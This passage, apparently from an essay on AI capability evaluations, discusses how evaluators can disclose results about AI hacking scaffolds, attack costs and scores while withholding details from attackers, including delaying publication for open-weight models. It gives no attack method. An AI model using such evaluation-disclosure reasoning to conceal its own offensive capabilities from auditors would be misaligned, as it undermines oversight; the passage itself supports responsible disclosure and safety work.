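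The evaluator can avoid this by publicly describing the scaffold only as "a free hacking framework", along with the hours of work involved, and giving the name, version and prompts only to auditors and government agencies. Outsiders then can't repeat the test exactly, which is a loss for researchers, but they can still tell whether the attacker they worry about could have such a scaffold.

Cost figures might also encourage people who hadn't realised how cheap an attack could be. But defenders need the same information. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz. A hospital can assess its risk better if it knows whether a successful attack would take a state agency or five people working for a week.

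More caution makes sense when the best scaffold is the evaluators' own and nothing as good is public. The evaluators can report that it took six person-months to build and solved ten more tasks than the adapted public one, without describing how it works. Attackers would learn that better scaffolds are possible, which they probably assume already. If even the score seems too dangerous to publish, the evaluators can delay it until the developer has strengthened its safeguards. Delay works poorly for an open-weight model because people may already have downloaded it. Auditors therefore need the full statement while the developer can still decide not to release the weights.
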